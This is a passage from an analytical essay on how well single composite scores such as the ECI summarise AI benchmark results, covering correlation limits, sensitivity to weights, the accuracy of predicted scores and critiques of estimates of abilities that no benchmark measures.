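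If the benchmarks, s₁ and s₂, and the composite, c, are standardised, their correlations equal their covariances. The smaller of c's two correlations cannot exceed their average, which is the covariance of c with (s₁ + s₂)/2. Because c has a standard deviation of 1, this covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of (s₁ + s₂)/2. The variance of (s₁ + s₂)/2 is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the benchmarks, so the limit is √((1 + r)/2). A composite that weights the two standardised benchmarks equally reaches this limit. The argument does not require c to be a weighted sum, so the limit also applies to the ECI and any other single number.

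For BBH and MMLU-Pro, r is 0.96 and the limit is 0.99, so one number can summarise both. For MATH and MuSR, r is −0.64 among the 188 models with subtask scores, and the limit is 0.42. Sha and Zhao use rank correlations here, whereas the theorem concerns ordinary ones, but converting between them assuming a normal distribution still gives a limit of 0.42. Across the full leaderboard, MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5, which gives a limit of 0.87. A composite can still track one of the two benchmarks well. For example, putting nearly all the weight on MATH gives a correlation close to 1 with MATH and close to −0.64 with MuSR.

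The same argument works for a domain with more abilities. If every pair of k abilities has correlation r, the limit is √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k). The table applies this formula to domains of rank 1, 2 and 3, ignoring noise. The last column shows the typical error in estimating a model's score on one ability from the best single number, if each ability has a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Rank of the domain | Correlation between abilities | Best correlation with all of them | Typical error in points |
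|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.58 | 12.2 |

If a domain's scores have rank 1, summarising them with a single score loses only the noise and quirks of individual benchmarks. At rank 2, the summary also loses one contrast between abilities, such as coding against mathematics in the example above, and at rank 3 it loses two. The size of the loss depends more on how strongly the abilities correlate than on the rank. A single score loses only about half as much, in points, for three abilities that correlate at 0.8 as for two unrelated abilities.

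These limits assume a composite that covers every ability equally, which a domain score based on only two benchmarks may not do. If a domain has three abilities that correlate at 0.5 with one another, and both benchmarks measure only one of them, the score correlates at no more than 0.5 with each of the other two. An analyst with only two benchmarks also cannot tell whether the domain has a third dimension. A model whose Math ECI comes from two competition-style tests might therefore be much better or worse at writing proofs than its score suggests.

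### How much do the weights matter?

The weight given to each benchmark can decide which model comes first. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six-benchmark Open LLM Leaderboard, and the leader under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them. 23 models came first at least once. The equal-weight leader ranks 441st of 4,576 models on MATH.

| How the random weights vary | Standard deviation of each weight | Leader changes |
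|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 5 percentage points | 12% |
| Moderately | 7 percentage points | 19% |
| All sets of weights equally likely | 14 percentage points | 38% |
| Most weight on one or two benchmarks | 29 percentage points | 63% |

The middle column follows from the distributions that Sha and Zhao used. Equal weights would be 16.7% each. The 38% figure includes some lopsided weightings that few people would use for a general leaderboard, since about 19% of those sets give a single benchmark more than half the total weight. When the weights were nearly equal, the leader kept its place 88% of the time.

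The leader changes with the weights because the benchmarks partly disagree and the top models have similar totals. Sha and Zhao attribute this fragility to redundant benchmarks, but redundancy reduces it. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, every set of weights would give the same leader. A leaderboard with thousands of fine-tunes is especially likely to have near-ties at the top, and swapping two variants of the same base model would matter little to anyone choosing between them. Even 441st place is within the top tenth.

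### Can predicted scores rank models?

Many users only want to know which of two models is better at a task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether BenchPress can predict this correctly. They hid half of each model's known scores and used BenchPress to predict them. Then, on each benchmark, they compared every pair of models in which at least one score was predicted.

| True gap between the models | Pairs | Order correct |
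|---|---|---|
| Any | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |

The pairs come from repeated trials on the same matrix, so they are far from independent. About two thirds of them include one real score, which makes the comparison easier than comparing two predictions. The scores in most pairs also differ by a lot, because the matrix contains models ranging from 1 billion parameters to the strongest of early 2026.

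The first and last rows imply that BenchPress ordered only about 56% of pairs correctly when the gap was under 5 points. This figure is rough because each percentage is a median across benchmarks. The median error of 4.6 points suggests similar accuracy. If errors are normally distributed, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so comparing one real score with one predicted score would give the right order about 62% of the time for a 2-point gap.

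Leading models are often this close. The five best coding models in Amin's data were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, and the same calculation gives 58% for a gap of that size. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on its own one-number index, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 were tied on the ECI at 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra sharing first place. Fable 5.1 had been at 164 in Lee's comparison, so its score had risen by as much as the gap Lee reported between it and Astra. Epoch AI refits all scores together when it adds data, so a model's ECI can change without any new results for that model.

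A 2-point gap in ECI amounts to about 4 percentage points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and a difficulty midway between the two models. Predictions with BenchPress's typical error would order such a pair correctly about 72% of the time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November. That is 8 points above the 166 that Lee gave for Astra, or about 16 percentage points on the same kind of benchmark. Predictions with the same typical error would almost never reverse the order of two models that far apart.

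### Abilities that no benchmark measures

Even perfect scores on every existing benchmark would leave out any ability that none of them tests. Wang describes each model as a position in a space of abilities, and each benchmark as measuring that position along one direction. If two models differ only in a direction that affects no score, the scores cannot distinguish them, however many benchmarks there are. This follows from simple algebra. For example, if no benchmark depends on noticing that a user is confused, two models could get the same score on every test and still differ greatly in that ability, and more questions on the same benchmarks would not reveal the difference.

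Wang also estimates how large the hidden differences are, but these estimates are much weaker. For the stronger half of the six-benchmark leaderboard, Wang calculates that two models could differ by up to 21.2 standardised units without this showing in their scores, which is 123 times the gap between the top two models. But in Wang's geometry every model lies within 5.05 units of the centre, so no two can be more than 10.1 apart, and a limit of 21.2 adds no information. Wang gets 21.2 by multiplying 10.1 by an angle of 2.10 radians, although the angle as Wang defines it cannot exceed π/2, or 1.57.

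Even a correct upper limit would not estimate the actual difference. Wang concludes that the ranking of any two models less than 21.2 units apart is indeterminate, but that rule would apply even to the best and worst models in the group.

Wang's other main figure is a 38% to 49% probability that the top two models on 12 benchmarks would change places if hidden abilities counted. The calculation defines a model's quality as the squared length of its ability vector. Abilities are measured from the average, so a model three standard deviations below average on everything gets the same quality as one three standard deviations above. A weighted sum of abilities, which Wang mentions as a possible replacement, would be more sensible.

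It also assumes that hidden abilities are independent of measured ones, and Wang's own data cast doubt on that. For the stronger half of the models, the participation ratio of 4.8 on 12 benchmarks corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between benchmarks. The average of any six would then correlate at about 0.78 with the average of the other six, so half the benchmarks could be used to predict a good deal about the rest. Wang also finds a mean rank correlation of 0.75 between different kinds of evaluation, such as accuracy tests and human preferences.

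To see how much independence matters, suppose quality is the sum of one measured and one hidden ability, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the chance that the model with the lower measured score is better overall.

| Lead on the measured ability | Hidden ability independent | Hidden ability correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 standard deviations | 48% | 45% |
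| 0.5 | 36% | 17% |
| 1 | 24% | 3% |

The gap in the first row is about as large as the one between Wang's top two models. Their order is close to a coin toss under either assumption because they are nearly tied. When one model has a clearer lead, the choice of assumption matters a lot, so we can't infer much about rankings in general from Wang's range.

The number of abilities, D, is equally uncertain. Wang's three methods give estimates from 6 to 184. If benchmarks pointed in random directions, they would on average capture 4.8/D of the variation in ability, which is 80% for the lowest estimate and 3% for the highest. But benchmark designers usually test abilities that people care about and on which models visibly differ, so the directions are not random.

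In a more direct test, Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two halves 500 times. The top model differed between the halves in 92% of trials, and on average 2.83 of the top five changed. This is good evidence that first place among 148 fairly strong models depends on which benchmarks a leaderboard includes. The test provides no evidence about abilities that none of the 12 benchmarks measure, because both halves were drawn from those 12.

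Unmeasured abilities may still be less correlated with the general factor than measured ones. If general capability partly reflects developers working on everything customers ask for, abilities that nobody tests may get little of that work. The low correlations for some safety measures also suggest this. Nobody can estimate an ability's correlation with the general factor without first building a test of it, so the 0.75 in the table could be much too high for some abilities.
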